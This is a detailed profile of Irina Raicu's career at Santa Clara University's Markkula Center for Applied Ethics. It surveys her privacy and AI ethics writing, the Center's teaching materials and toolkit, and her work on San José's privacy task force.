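# Irina Raicu: from attorney to director of Internet Ethics at the Markkula Center

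## Education, legal practice and the move to the Markkula Center

Irina Raicu, a lawyer by training, runs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, in Silicon Valley. Applied ethics is the use of ethical reasoning in practical decisions in work and public life. In October 2026, the center's page *Irina Raicu* listed her subjects as online privacy, the effects of social media on society, the digital divide (the gap between people with and without good internet access), and the ethics of encryption and artificial intelligence. She also writes for newspapers and magazines and, with colleagues, helps companies draft policies on responsible technology.

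Raicu came to Internet ethics through two degrees in literature, a law degree and some time in private legal practice. Her degrees and her posts at the Center are easy to confirm, but almost nothing about her legal practice is public.

### Degrees and legal practice

Raicu has a bachelor's degree in English from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in English and American literature from San José State University. The Center gives no year for either. She earned her J.D. at Santa Clara University School of Law; *Query Results*, an interview about AI in Santa Clara Magazine, lists her as "J.D. '09". She had come to the United States as a teenage refugee from Romania. Her biography at Sinai and Synapses, an organization focused on religion and science, links that background to her concern with how people use the internet and the ethical implications of that use around the world.

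RSA Conference's *Irina Raicu*, a speaker biography from a cybersecurity conference, describes her as "formerly an attorney in private practice", and the other biographies that mention this period use the same few words. None of them gives an employer, a field of law, a year or the state where she was admitted to the bar. If she practiced only after graduating in 2009, and stopped when she went to work at the Center, where she was already writing by about October 2012, she cannot have practiced for much more than three years. Nothing in the biographies indicates that she worked on privacy law, though her later career might suggest it.

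### The privacy credential

Raicu is also a Certified Information Privacy Professional for the United States (CIPP/US). The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) awards this credential to people who pass its exam on US privacy law. According to the IAPP's *CIPP/US Study Guide* (2025), the credential dates from October 2004 and was the first professional certification in privacy.

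The exam now lasts two and a half hours and has 90 questions, of which the IAPP scores 75. The IAPP's *CIPP/US Body of Knowledge* (2024) opens with the branches of the US government and the sources of law, such as constitutions, legislation and regulations, then covers the rules that bind businesses. The IAPP's training course for the exam covers data breaches, workplace privacy, limits on what companies may collect about people, and government access to data that companies hold. Candidates must also know the legal requirements for moving sensitive personal data between the United States and other places, including the European Union.

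The IAPP revises this syllabus regularly; its *CIPP/US Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. Raicu must have passed an exam based on an earlier version, because O'Reilly's *Irina Raicu*, a biography for the technology publisher's March 2019 data conference, already lists the credential. The year she earned it is unknown.

Raicu's CIPP/US credential is good evidence that she knows US privacy law, but it doesn't show whether she holds a law license today. A private association grants the credential as proof of knowledge, and both lawyers and privacy consultants take the exam. The exam has no official prerequisites, according to TechTarget's *10 CIPP/US practice questions to test your privacy knowledge*, so candidates need neither a law degree nor admission to a bar. The credential doesn't permit its holder to practice law. In California, only active licensees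 of the State Bar may do so, according to Justia's copy of *Business and Professions Code Section 6125* (2020).

### The Markkula Center

*A University Applied Ethics Center* (Green, DeCosse and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the Markkula Center's history. Raicu and her six co-authors were writing about their own Center. Santa Clara's president, William Rewak, launched it in 1986 with the philosophy professor Manuel Velasquez as founding director and seed money from Mike and Linda Markkula. Mike Markkula, then chairman of Apple Computer, had long worried that American education was neglecting ethics and producing a generation of "ethical agnostics".

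Velasquez ran the Center from a back room in the old university library. Working closely with Markkula, he decided that it would deal with the practical use of ethics in people's personal and professional lives and cover many fields, while other centers kept to business or medicine. Markkula insisted that it belong to the whole university rather than to a single school. The couple gave an initial endowment under the next president, Paul Locatelli, who took office in 1988. The university then named the Center after them, which Locatelli had to persuade them to accept.

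By 2020 the Center had more than 25 staff and eleven main areas of work, from bioethics to journalism. Staff spent about 90 percent of their time on people and organizations outside the university. The Center supports academic research but works mainly with practitioners, the people who make the decisions. This helps explain how Raicu, with a law degree and a professional certificate but no doctorate in philosophy, could run one of its programs.

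The Center's method begins with a concrete dilemma. Its best-known tool, *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, offers five ethical "lenses" and a set of steps for applying them to a case. Users are then to reach their own decision. The wider approach draws on utilitarianism, which judges an act by its effects on everyone's well-being, and on theories of rights, the social contract, virtue and the common good. It is pluralist in this sense, but not relativist. Green and colleagues hold that ethical questions have right answers, or at least best possible ones, and that these bind people whatever they want. They also describe the Center as an ethics center at a Catholic university rather than a Catholic ethics center.

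The lenses can conflict. An act that does the most good overall may violate somebody's rights, and a list of lenses doesn't settle which should take priority. The seven authors concede that philosophers may regret how little attention the Center pays to meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. They reply that the practical approach works for real-world decisions. They cite more than a million downloads as a sign of the framework's reach. This is good evidence of demand, but rather weak evidence that reading the framework improved anyone's decisions.

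*Apps and Privacy*, an early piece by Raicu, illustrates the method with the case of Path, a social networking app. In February 2012 a blogger in Singapore reported that Path was copying its users' entire contact lists to the company's servers, unencrypted, without asking them. The founder first defended this as an "industry best practice", but within a day he apologized, and the company deleted the data. Raicu describes these events and then asks whether the collection was unethical before the blogger exposed it, what the designers should have done differently, whether the apology was enough, and whether Apple shared the blame, since its platform let apps take contact lists without notifying anyone. She doesn't answer these questions, but refers readers to a summary of what good ethical judgment involves.

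That restraint fits the Center's view of itself as a nonpartisan "honest broker". As an institution, it declines to comment on some disputes, such as whether the university's part-time faculty should unionize. Its staff do publish opinion pieces, though, so the views Raicu has published under her own name are best read as hers, not the Center's.

### The Internet Ethics program, and when Raicu joined it

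The Center worked on internet issues well before it had an internet ethics program. It has run a lecture series with the university's High Tech Law Institute since 2005, according to its *Internet Ethics Programs*. The list of past events in its *IT, Ethics, and Law Lecture Series* begins with a panel on video games in November 2005. A panel on the ethics and politics of search engines followed three months later, and its speakers included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research.

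The Internet Ethics program began in 2012, according to Green and colleagues. But Santa Clara Magazine's *Who's responsible for tech industry ethics?* (2014), first published on 13 June 2014, calls the program "3-year-old", which would put its start in 2011. The 2012 date deserves more trust because Raicu is among the people who gave it, and the magazine's journalist may have been counting 2014 as the program's third calendar year.

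The program's main concern from the start was privacy. Specialists were then discussing "privacy by design", the idea that a company should build privacy into a product from the beginning instead of adding it later. The Center's staff reasoned that this work would fall to software engineers, who therefore needed to learn about ethics while they were still students. By 2014 the program's materials also covered net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), unequal access to fast connections, and the shortage of women among the designers of digital products. Raicu was also watching how technology companies treated their workers. She told the magazine that giving perks to programmers but not to janitors, guards or cafeteria staff created "two different societies" inside one firm. The program started a blog in 2013 and revived it in the summer of 2014,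 according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *More to Say about Internet Ethics* (2014). Raicu is the only person on the program's staff list.

No biography gives the date she joined the Center. The earliest trace of her there is the case study on Path, dated 1 October 2012, which identifies her as "Internet Ethics Program manager". But someone later updated the page to mention Path's February 2013 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and could have added her job title then. A panel on 23 January 2013 is stronger evidence. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Privacy by Design* (2013) lists her among the speakers as program manager, alongside technologists from Mozilla, Princeton and the privacy startup Disconnect.

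By June 2014 she was director, the title Santa Clara Magazine's article uses, so the change came in the 17 months after that panel. It is unclear whether it meant a bigger job or only a better title. It is also unclear when she arrived. The program started in 2012, which is equally consistent with her having run it from the first day, joined some months later, or worked at the Center before the program existed.

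She has kept the title since. *Ethics in Technology Practice* (Vallor, Green and Raicu, 2018), a set of training materials for technology companies, lists her as Director of Internet Ethics, and the Center's page still listed her in the post in October 2026.

| Degree, credential or post | Date | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree in English, UC Berkeley | Unknown | |
| Master's degree in English and American literature, San José State | Unknown | |
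| J.D., Santa Clara University School of Law | 2009 | Santa Clara Magazine |
| Attorney in private practice | Unknown | |
| CIPP/US | Unknown; held by March 2019 | O'Reilly |
| Internet Ethics program manager, Markkula Center | Start unknown; in post by January 2013, probably by October 2012 | Markkula Center for Applied Ethics; Raicu |
| Director of the Internet Ethics program | Start unknown; in post by June 2014 and still in October 2026 | Santa Clara Magazine; Markkula Center for Applied Ethics |

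### How her biographies have changed

Raicu's biographies follow a common template. The undated one at RSA Conference is probably the oldest, since it does not mention AI. Its list of subjects includes net neutrality, big data and the right to be forgotten, meaning a person's claim to have old information about them removed from search results. O'Reilly's version of March 2019 adds the ethics of AI, her refugee background and her membership of a working group at the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, civil society groups and academic centers.

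By October 2026, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' page on Raicu no longer mentioned net neutrality or the right to be forgotten, and it described her involvement with the Partnership on AI in the past tense. Additions included her place in the first cohort of San José's privacy advisory task force and her work on companies' AI policies. *Irina Raicu*, a recent biography from the climate forum Climate One, adds that she led the organizing of a public conference on AI and the environment.

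The Center's page also no longer mentions her private practice, though it keeps her law degree and privacy credential. Her biographies for RSA Conference, O'Reilly and Sinai and Synapses all included the practice. Nobody has given a reason for the change. The most likely one is that, after more than a decade at the Center, a few years of earlier work no longer merit a line in a short biography. An omission from the page doesn't prove that something no longer matters, or even that it has stopped. The two conference biographies credit her with running the lecture series on technology, ethics and law, which the Center's page no longer mentions. But on 4 February 2026 she was on stage for that series, in conversation with Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

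## Teaching materials, company training and advisory work

The lecture series that brought Horvitz to campus in 2026 had led in 2013 to the Internet Ethics program's first teaching materials. Raicu and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan spoke at the series' panel on privacy by design that January. In *New Teaching Modules on Data Ethics and Cybersecurity Ethics*, Raicu recalls that an event on this subject, evidently that panel, left several people at the Center wanting to continue the conversation with engineering students.

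### Ethics in the programming course

The Center expected software engineers to build privacy into products, but Raicu told Santa Clara Magazine that the ethics training available to them was "pretty limited". ABET, which accredits university engineering programs, has required ethics teaching since 2000. According to Pacific Standard's *Should All Software Engineers Be Required to Take an Ethics Course?*, the standard cases were disasters such as the Challenger explosion and the fire-prone Ford Pinto. Programmers more often cause other kinds of harm. Facebook, for example, outed several University of Texas students to their families by automatically telling their friends that the students had joined a group called Queer Chorus.

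Programmers also work with fewer checks than civil engineers, whose projects go through years of oversight. Narayanan and Vallor (2014) point out in *Why Software Engineering Courses Should Include Ethics Coverage* that short development cycles have weakened, and in some cases ended, review by managers and lawyers. A software engineer may send code straight to users.

The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics decided to write a module for introductory programming courses rather than a separate ethics course. *The Revised Version of "Introduction to Software Engineering Ethics" Is Now Live*, by the Center, cites a warning by Joseph Herkert, a writer on engineering education, that a separate course can make ethics look like "a sidebar". Santa Clara's engineering school had taught software engineering ethics for at least twenty years. According to Green and colleagues, the module was for professors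 elsewhere who might lack the time or support to write their own materials.

This plan relied on instructors who had never taught ethics. Raicu called it a "leap of faith." The Center hoped that engineering professors would feel comfortable leading the discussions and thought they were the best people to do so. That is plausible, since students may take ethics more seriously from the person who teaches them to code. But the Center's announcements give the number of instructors without describing how the classes went.

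### The three modules

The Center began work on the first module in March 2013 with Shannon Vallor, a Santa Clara philosophy professor who also taught ethics to graduate engineers. Green and colleagues say it came out that July. But Pacific Standard reported in September 2013 that the module had appeared "earlier this month", and the Center's 2015 announcement also gives September. The Center may have posted it in July and promoted it in September.

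*An Introduction to Software Engineering Ethics* takes one to three class periods and consists of a reading, case studies, exercises and homework. In one case, a father named Mike sends a deposit to hold his daughter's place at college, but a software glitch at his bank loses it. The bank promises to restore the money after an investigation that will take weeks. Mike can't find the money elsewhere, and his daughter doesn't start college that fall.

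Vallor was the module's main author. The page for the revised edition credits Vallor and Narayanan (2015), while the Center's announcements name only Vallor. Raicu helped get the module made and spoke about it to the press, but she is not one of its authors.

The 2015 revision added guidance for instructors who could spare one, two or three class periods, and expanded the bibliography. Vallor was planning more case studies in 2013, but the revision included only the original ones. In January and February 2018 the Center published two more modules, on data ethics and cybersecurity ethics. Vallor wrote both, and Accenture Labs, part of the consulting firm Accenture, paid for them.

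The Center gives the software module away but requires instructors to ask for written permission, so it can count them:

| Date | Reported users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 7 schools | Pacific Standard |
| June 2014 | 21 colleges and universities | Santa Clara Magazine |
| 2015 | 35 professors, most of them at colleges and universities | Markkula Center for Applied Ethics |
| February 2018 | More than 100 instructors, in the US and 16 other countries | Raicu |
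| 2020 | More than 140 instructors, in more than 20 countries | Green and colleagues |

The 2014 figure also covers the program's other materials. A request for permission shows that an instructor meant to use the module, but not how many students saw it or what they learned from it.

### Ethics in Technology Practice

In *Rethinking Ethics Training in Silicon Valley*, an essay for The Atlantic, Raicu (2017) called for ethics training at universities, in coding "bootcamps" and perhaps in the onboarding of new employees. She wrote that new ethical norms, like laws, take time to form, but that a first ethical analysis of a new product can happen quickly. Many technologists, she argued, had never learned even to spot an ethical issue. She conceded that no training can prevent unethical decisions. She also gave the training a political purpose, drawing on the technologist Maciej Ceglowski's claim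 that pressure from employees is the only effective lever against technology companies.

*Ethics in Technology Practice* followed in August 2018. In *A Practical New Resource for Tech Ethics*, Vallor, Raicu and Green present it as their response to that essay. Brian Green directs the Center's separate Technology Ethics program. Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, funded the work through its Tech and Society Solutions Lab. The lab's head, Paula Goldman, described the grant as "an experimental intervention with engineering talent in large tech firms". The authors tried out some of the materials in a workshop at X, part of Google's parent company Alphabet. These details come from Santa Clara University's *Ethics in Tech* (2018), a press release that names Vallor as author, "in collaboration with" Green and Raicu.

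The set has ten documents, including a teaching guide, case studies, sample slides and a list of best practices. Vallor and colleagues compare ethical issues to birds. Both are everywhere and vary a great deal, and people in the habit of looking for them see more, especially in groups. An engineer needn't be a moral philosopher to spot ethical issues, just as an expert birdwatcher needn't be an ornithologist. But the three authors want qualified technology ethicists to lead the company workshops, a stricter condition than the Center had set for the classroom module.

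The central document is a set of seven routines for product teams, which Vallor, in *Ethical Toolkit*, published under her name alone:

1. *Ethical risk sweeping.* At fixed stages of a project the team meets to look for choices that could cause significant harm, and each member has to present some. Vallor likens this to testing a system for security holes: a team that finds nothing is pleased, and keeps testing.
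2. *Ethical pre-mortems and post-mortems.* After a failure, the team works out how several small mistakes combined to cause it. Before launch, it imagines that the project has failed for ethical reasons and asks how that could have happened.
3. *Expanding the ethical circle.* The team lists everyone the product will affect, asks whose interests it has assumed instead of asking about, and consults them. In Vallor's example, the designers of a social app for people with autism learn that many of them don't see autism as a problem for technology to solve.
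4. *Case-based analysis.* The team finds similar products from the past, notes where they resemble its own and where they differ, looks at what happened to them, and decides which lessons carry over.
5. *Remembering the ethical benefits of creative work.* The team asks whether people will really be better off with the product, and what it is willing to sacrifice to do the job right.
6. *Think about the terrible people.* The team asks who will want to abuse the product, who will use it stupidly, and what in the design rewards them.
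7. *Closing the loop.* The company gathers evidence of the product's effects after launch and makes particular people responsible for acting on it.

In its *Sample Design Workflow*, the Center suggests using case-based analysis for a project's first idea, expanding the circle for the early sketches, and risk sweeping and the pre-mortem for the feasibility assessment.

### Two of the tools applied to a location-sharing app

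Suppose a company is designing an app that shows users' locations to their friends on a live map. The app keeps a 90-day history of each user's movements and alerts friends whenever a user switches sharing off.

At the sketch stage, the designers use the third tool, expanding the circle, to question their assumption that every user wants to be found. Friends at a music festival probably do. A teenager whose parents insist on the app, or an employee whose manager does, is less likely to want this, and neither can easily refuse. The app also affects people who never install it. If a user spends every night at a new boyfriend's apartment, the map reveals his address too. Vallor tells teams to ask how they know what people's interests are, so the designers interview some teenagers and the staff of a domestic violence shelter. They learn that some people share their location only because refusing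 would start a fight, which makes a tap on "I agree" weak evidence of consent.

With the sixth tool, the designers begin by considering how an abuser could use the product. A jealous husband could borrow his wife's phone for a minute, turn on location sharing and track her without her knowledge. The 90-day history would show him her routine, and he would get an alert as soon as she tried to hide her location. He would not need to hack anything, because the company built both features into the product. The designers can cut the history to a day, make sharing expire after a few hours, remind the phone's owner every week who can see her location, and remove the alert.

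Dropping the alert creates a new problem, because the parents of a nine-year-old have good reason to want to know when the signal stops. A woman hiding from her husband has a stronger reason to keep him from finding out. The designers could limit alerts to children's accounts, but then they'd have to stop the husband from registering his wife as a child. The two tools help the team see this conflict before launch, but the team still has to settle it. Sometimes it may be right to stop the project. In one of Vallor's examples, a company plans tracking devices for children's shirt collars, realizes that predators and stalkers could use them, and shelves the project until it can restrict their use.

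### Evidence of reach, and the charge of public relations

Staff have used the *Ethics in Technology Practice* materials to run training at Google, X and several other companies, according to Green and colleagues. Non-disclosure agreements keep the names of the others confidential. At one of them, the program went through a "scale-up to sixty thousand employees". Green and colleagues don't say how long the training lasted or how many of those employees had finished it. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Helping Build Ethical Technology*, Brian Green and Raicu report growing demand and say they are "making a real impact".

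All these claims come from the Center, and the figures measure use of the materials, not their effect on decisions. In 2014, the Center looked for lasting effects in a different program by surveying 137 former students of its health care ethics internship. Forty percent replied, and the reported effects included being more willing to speak up about ethical dilemmas. Self-reports are modest evidence, but Green and colleagues offer nothing comparable for the technology materials.

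The gap matters because a common objection to ethics training in companies is that it can serve as public relations. When legislators propose binding rules, a company can point to its workshops as proof that it already behaves responsibly. Meanwhile, executives keep control of the business model, which may be the source of the harm. Some critics conclude that the real subject is power, justice or human rights rather than ethics.

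Raicu and Jonathan Kwan, a philosopher and former postdoctoral fellow at the Center, replied to these critics in September 2023 in *When It’s About Power/Justice/Human Rights, It IS about Ethics*. They argue that ethics already covers what the critics care about, since it includes the questions of who should have power and which uses of it are legitimate. In their view, a critic who wants to talk about justice instead must either drop other concerns, such as empathy and prudence, or stretch "justice" until it is as broad as "ethics". They add that human rights law also leaves questions open, such as what to do when two rights conflict. Raicu and Kwan grant that the critics are right to object to a thin, unpolitical kind of ethics that helps companies avoid regulation. They think society will always need both ethics and law.

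This is a good defense of the word "ethics" but a weaker one of the workshops, since a company can want training for its publicity value even if the trainer has a broad idea of ethics. Vallor's toolkit comes closer to answering the objection. She writes that a company with a values statement, a chief ethics officer and compulsory training still has "little more than ethics vaporware" if it does nothing to build ethical practice into its procedures and incentives. Vallor, Green and Raicu say much the same in their overview, but they also tell companies that an ethical reputation helps attract talent, a benefit critics suspect companies of wanting. Because of the non-disclosure agreements, outsiders can't check whether the Center's clients changed their incentives.

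Raicu's 2017 essay contains another possible reply, that training gives engineers some power over their employer if it teaches them to recognize and object to harmful projects. The Center's accounts of the workshops don't include an example of this.

### Advisory work and the lecture series

The Center joined the Partnership on AI in the autumn of 2017. In *Addressing the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 6 November that year, Raicu noted that the Partnership's members ranged from Microsoft, Google and Facebook to Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union. She was most concerned about jobs. A New Yorker article had described how executives treated automation with "enormous diplomacy", and she objected to diplomacy that hid automation's consequences from people. She asked the Partnership for "enormous" clarity and bluntness instead.

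Raicu belonged to the Partnership's first working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI. She was a member by 2018, but no biography gives the dates she joined or left. According to Climate One's biography, she remains active in the Partnership, where she has also presented her idea of "AI-free zones". Brian Green represented the Center at the Partnership in 2018, and by 2020 four of the Center's staff worked regularly with the organization.

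According to O'Reilly's biography of Raicu, she was still managing the "IT, Ethics, and Law" lectures in March 2019. Speakers had already included the journalist Julia Angwin, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Julie Brill, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

Raicu's advice to companies on their AI policies is harder to trace, because the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics gives no names or dates.

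Her work for San José is much better documented. The city set up a privacy task force in November 2018 to advise on its "smart city" projects, and gave Raicu one of two seats for academics. The task force had limited influence. According to the City of San José's *Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce* (2018), it could only advise an internal working group, every recommendation needed a two-thirds majority, and the working group would not consider dissenting opinions.

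In March 2022 the task force discussed cameras that record the license plates of passing cars. The ACLU's representative opposed them outright. According to the City of San José's *San José Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce Meeting Minutes* (2022), Raicu took the narrower position that the city should not deploy the cameras until it had clarified and changed its policy on authorized uses, sharing data with other agencies, and who could request an audit. The task force agreed that the system should record who had searched it, when, and for what.

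Raicu left within the next three months, since the City of San José (2022) omits her from the members listed on its agenda for 8 June. Another member, Roxana Marachi of the NAACP, resigned in May. In *The ‘Capital of Silicon Valley’ Is Ignoring Its Privacy Experts*, she told Motherboard that the task force had learned of the camera purchase only after the city signed the contract, and she had come to think the group was largely performative. The city replied that the task force had never been an approval body.

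Raicu declined to tell Motherboard about her experience on the task force. She said that such groups can help, but that a city collecting more data must enlarge its privacy and cybersecurity staff to match. San José, with a million residents, had three people working on privacy and six on cybersecurity. She said a volunteer group that met three or four times a year was "in no position to do this work".

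## Her writing on privacy, AI decisions and human accountability

Raicu publishes mostly on the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' blog, *Internet Ethics: Views from Silicon Valley*. She is its "primary contributor", but colleagues and guests also write for it, so a post without a byline may not be hers. According to the Center, she has also written for The Atlantic, USA Today, Forbes, MarketWatch, Slate, the San Francisco Chronicle and Recode.

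### Privacy before AI

Many of the blog's posts from 2014 and 2015 deal with privacy. *Internet Ethics*, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' archive of the early blog, lists posts on the right to be forgotten and on people who say they have "nothing to hide". Another post is an objection to calling what people write on social media "content", on the grounds that the word turns their conversations into a commodity.

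Raicu's essay on Charles Dickens and big data dates from 1 May 2014. It is now on Vox's site and is probably her piece for Recode, whose archive Vox took over. She described its argument in a February 2025 podcast interview, The Deep View's *The ethics of artificial intelligence*. The children in Dickens's novel *Hard Times* grow up on facts and calculation, without play or imagination, which stunts them. Dickens suggests keeping arithmetic for material objects and finding other means to govern people, whom he calls "awful unknown quantities". Raicu agrees, arguing that data about people leaves out whatever nobody can count and that no one ever fully knows another person's mind.

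*The Ethics of Ad-Blocking*, a Markkula Center for Applied Ethics post from the autumn of 2015, has no byline, but Raicu almost certainly wrote it. Its author recalls telling a Mashable reporter that people might one day have a duty to block ads, and Raicu was making a similar case to reporters at the time. Publishers were accusing people who blocked ads of theft and of breaking an "implied contract" with the sites they read. The post argues that this debate confuses advertising with tracking, since a site can show an ad without recording what its readers do elsewhere. In a survey the post cites, people who didn't yet block ads said that misuse of their personal information was the most likely reason they would start.

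The post's other concern is "malvertising", in which criminals buy ads that carry malware. Ad networks let buyers choose an audience by browser, operating system and country, and criminals can use the same options to target vulnerable computers. An infected computer can infect others, so blocking ads might become a duty to other people as well as a right. In Digiday's *What would Kant do?*, Raicu called ad blocking "a defensive move" against a practice that was itself unethical.

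In *(When) Is Adblocking Wrong?*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas considers three objections to ad blocking: that readers use a publisher's property without meeting the owner's conditions, that they become complicit in wrongdoing by the makers of the software, and that they free-ride on readers who do see the ads. He concludes that some ad blocking is wrong for these reasons, but not all of it. Raicu's argument from self-defense works well against a site that tracks its readers, but is weaker against a small publisher whose ads neither track anyone nor carry malware. She concedes in the post that such publishers suffer for practices they barely control. Fortune (2015) defended ad blocking that September, but also expected some publishers to go out of business.

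Raicu told The Deep View that when people say they don't care about privacy, she asks whether there is anything they'd keep from their parents or their employer, and there always is. She doesn't think it is her place to tell people what to post, but she asks whether they understand what will happen to their data, have a choice, and can change their minds later. She also wants data to have expiration dates, because nobody can know who will hold it in a hundred years. Officials in some European countries, for example, kept careful lists of their Jewish residents without knowing that the Nazis would use them.

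In the same interview, Raicu recalled that the Internet Ethics program didn't exist before she took the job, so she probably ran it from its start in 2012. She remembered being hired as director, but the Center's early pages list her as program manager, and Digiday still used that title during the ad-blocking dispute.

Raicu had turned to AI by 6 January 2017, when she published *Adding "E" to "AI"*. The post surveys new efforts in AI ethics, including a museum exhibit on social robots and a 138-page report by the engineers' association IEEE, which had asked the public for comments. Raicu wondered whether the technology companies' new Partnership on AI would be as open. She noted that Google had promised an AI ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and that nobody outside the company knew whether the board had ever met. The Center joined the Partnership ten months later.

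### AI-free zones

Raicu set out her main positions on AI in her spring 2019 interview with Santa Clara Magazine. She proposed "AI-free zones", areas of life where people should make the decisions themselves. In some areas, such as marriage, social norms are still changing and people want very different things. She argued that because machine learning finds patterns in past choices, a system that makes these decisions would build in the norms of the past, but society needs room to grow, "morally as well". She added that marking off such areas would increase trust in AI where it does a better job than people.

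If someone had trained a matchmaking system on American marriages in 1960, when many states still banned interracial marriage, it would have found very few interracial couples and recommended very few. If people had followed its advice, the next set of data would have looked much the same, and the system would have seemed accurate.

Raicu was answering a writer, whom she didn't name, who claimed that algorithms would eventually make "better" decisions about whom to marry. Seth Stephens-Davidowitz makes a strong case of this kind in his book *Don't Trust Your Gut*. As the Prindle Institute summarizes it, data on thousands of people like you is a better guide to whom to marry or where to live than your instincts. But people's instincts come from the past too. A mother who disapproves of her son's fiancée may be applying the norms of 1960, and nobody can inspect or retrain her instincts.

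The legal scholars Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky weaken Raicu's premise in another way by distinguishing algorithms that simply reflect existing data, including its biases, from algorithms that designers deliberately steer toward a policy. A designer could therefore set the matchmaking system to ignore race. That would stop it from repeating the past, but it would also let a company decide which norms to change and when, which Raicu also objects to.

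Her argument is much stronger against a system that decides for people than against one that advises them, since people can ignore advice. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar distinction in *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls* (Nautilus). He would gladly let computers drive, because he thinks they could prevent perhaps 90 percent of traffic accidents, but he doesn't want them to have authority over whom people marry or vote for. A proposal for "AI-free sanctuaries" in The Journal (2023) sounds like Raicu's but has a different basis. It mainly aims to protect rights such as privacy from surveillance, and it calls for strong regulation.

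### Accountability and bias laundering

In 2019 Raicu also argued that people must answer for what AI does, because she saw it as "humans all the way down". She borrowed the term "bias laundering" from software developers to describe how an algorithm can make results look objective even when its data or designers are biased. For example, a bank could turn down an applicant and blame the score, though its own staff chose the data, the target and the cutoff.

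Raicu published her opening remarks to a California town hall in March 2023 as *On AI and the Need for Consumer (Consumed?) Protection*. AI systems were already screening job and loan applications, grading essays and influencing bail decisions. She said the company that buys such a system is its consumer, while the people it is used to judge are more like "the consumed". She endorsed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which would let people opt out of automated systems where appropriate and take a problem to a person who could fix it. She called these principles "extremely aspirational" and asked for new regulation.

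The main philosophical objection is the "responsibility gap", which The Creative Process' *The Ethics of AI* lists among the subjects of the philosopher Sven Nyholm's work. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. A system that learns may do something that its designers didn't intend, its owner couldn't predict and its user had no time to stop. Nobody then deserves blame in the ordinary sense, and insisting that somebody take it may just punish whoever was closest.

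The law partly addresses this, because it can make a company pay without proof that anyone there was at fault. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, and according to Lawfare, insurers have started to cover such claims. This fits Raicu's 2019 statement that accountability "has to be placed somewhere". Her position holds up well as a rule about who must explain a decision and put it right, but not as a claim that some person is always to blame.

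### OpenAI's withheld text generator

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, and declined to release the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Raicu disagreed with critics who called this an empty gesture. She argued that few people had the resources to build such a model, so holding it back would slow its spread and leave time for "guardrails or countermeasures". She also thought the public argument over the decision was useful.

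The critics had a good case. Other groups knew the general method and would soon catch up. Until then, outside researchers couldn't check OpenAI's warnings or study the full model's output to learn how to detect it.

OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published a replica and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000, so Raicu's premise about resources held for about six months. That November OpenAI released the full model with a tool for detecting its output, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did produce a countermeasure, as she had hoped, but the tool was modest. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm, because the lack of misuse could equally mean that GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous. Three years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a far more capable system, to the public.

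### Which arguments depended on AI's limits

In the 2019 interview, Raicu said that people "understand context and translate among concepts" and that AI was a long way from doing so. AI is no longer a long way from it. In late 2026, the leading models can follow long documents and conversations, explain an idea from one field in the terms of another, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

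Part of her case for AI-free zones did depend on the limits of earlier AI. She doubted that an algorithm could choose a spouse well because the choice is so complex and personal. A model that has read years of someone's messages can take much of that complexity into account, so whether it would choose badly is now an empirical question. Her argument about norms applies even if the model chooses well. If anything, better advice makes that argument more pressing, because more people will follow the advice.

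Accountability did not depend on the remark either, though it gets harder to enforce as systems do more work unsupervised. Her defense of OpenAI assumed that a model could do harm whether or not it understood anything, and more capable models strengthen that assumption.

Raicu still talks about context, but she usually means the situation in which people use AI. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Kinder, Gentler DOGE?* quotes her telling the broadcaster KQED, about California's AI deals, that much depends on "which contexts and how" the state uses the technology. The Center's *How AI Chatbots are Helping Some People Have Hard Conversations* reports that she told the New York Times that the right words between two people depend on who they are, and that "there is no formula". A chatbot with information about both people could now meet some of that objection. She also worried that using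 a chatbot for personal messages would undermine trust, which better wording doesn't address.

Some of her remarks to The Deep View in February 2025 are also dated. She said generative AI had no obvious useful applications yet, except perhaps writing code, and called its art "pretty crappy". She also compared human art to theater, which survived the movies because some people still want to see other people on stage, and that argument doesn't depend on AI art being bad.

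### Toys, chatbots and features nobody chose

Raicu told The Deep View that AI's most urgent problem was its effect on children. She has written about talking toys since 2015, when she criticized Hello Barbie, a doll that recorded children's conversations and made them available to their parents. Children tell dolls things because nobody else is listening, and when Raicu asked adults who had played with dolls how they would have felt about such a doll, it "boggled people's mind".

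Raicu returned to the subject on 19 December 2025 in *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*. A consumer group had found that toys for ages 3 to 12 ran largely on the same models as adult chatbots, which the AI companies don't recommend for children. One company withdrew its teddy bear after tests showed that it would discuss unsuitable topics, but put it back on sale a week later. Another toy promised not to tell anyone what it heard, though its maker's policy let the company share conversations with other firms. A third lowered its voice and insisted that Taiwan was part of China.

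Later tests support her concern. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable", and Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 27 percent of responses in its tests weren't appropriate for children, including some that touched on self-harm and drugs. But Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* acknowledges that some of these toys might become valuable learning tools. Curio, which makes one of the toys that Common Sense Media tested, told Education Week that it puts "parent permission and control at the center". That is a reasonable answer on safety, but it doesn't address Raicu's earlier objection to Hello Barbie, that parents could listen in.

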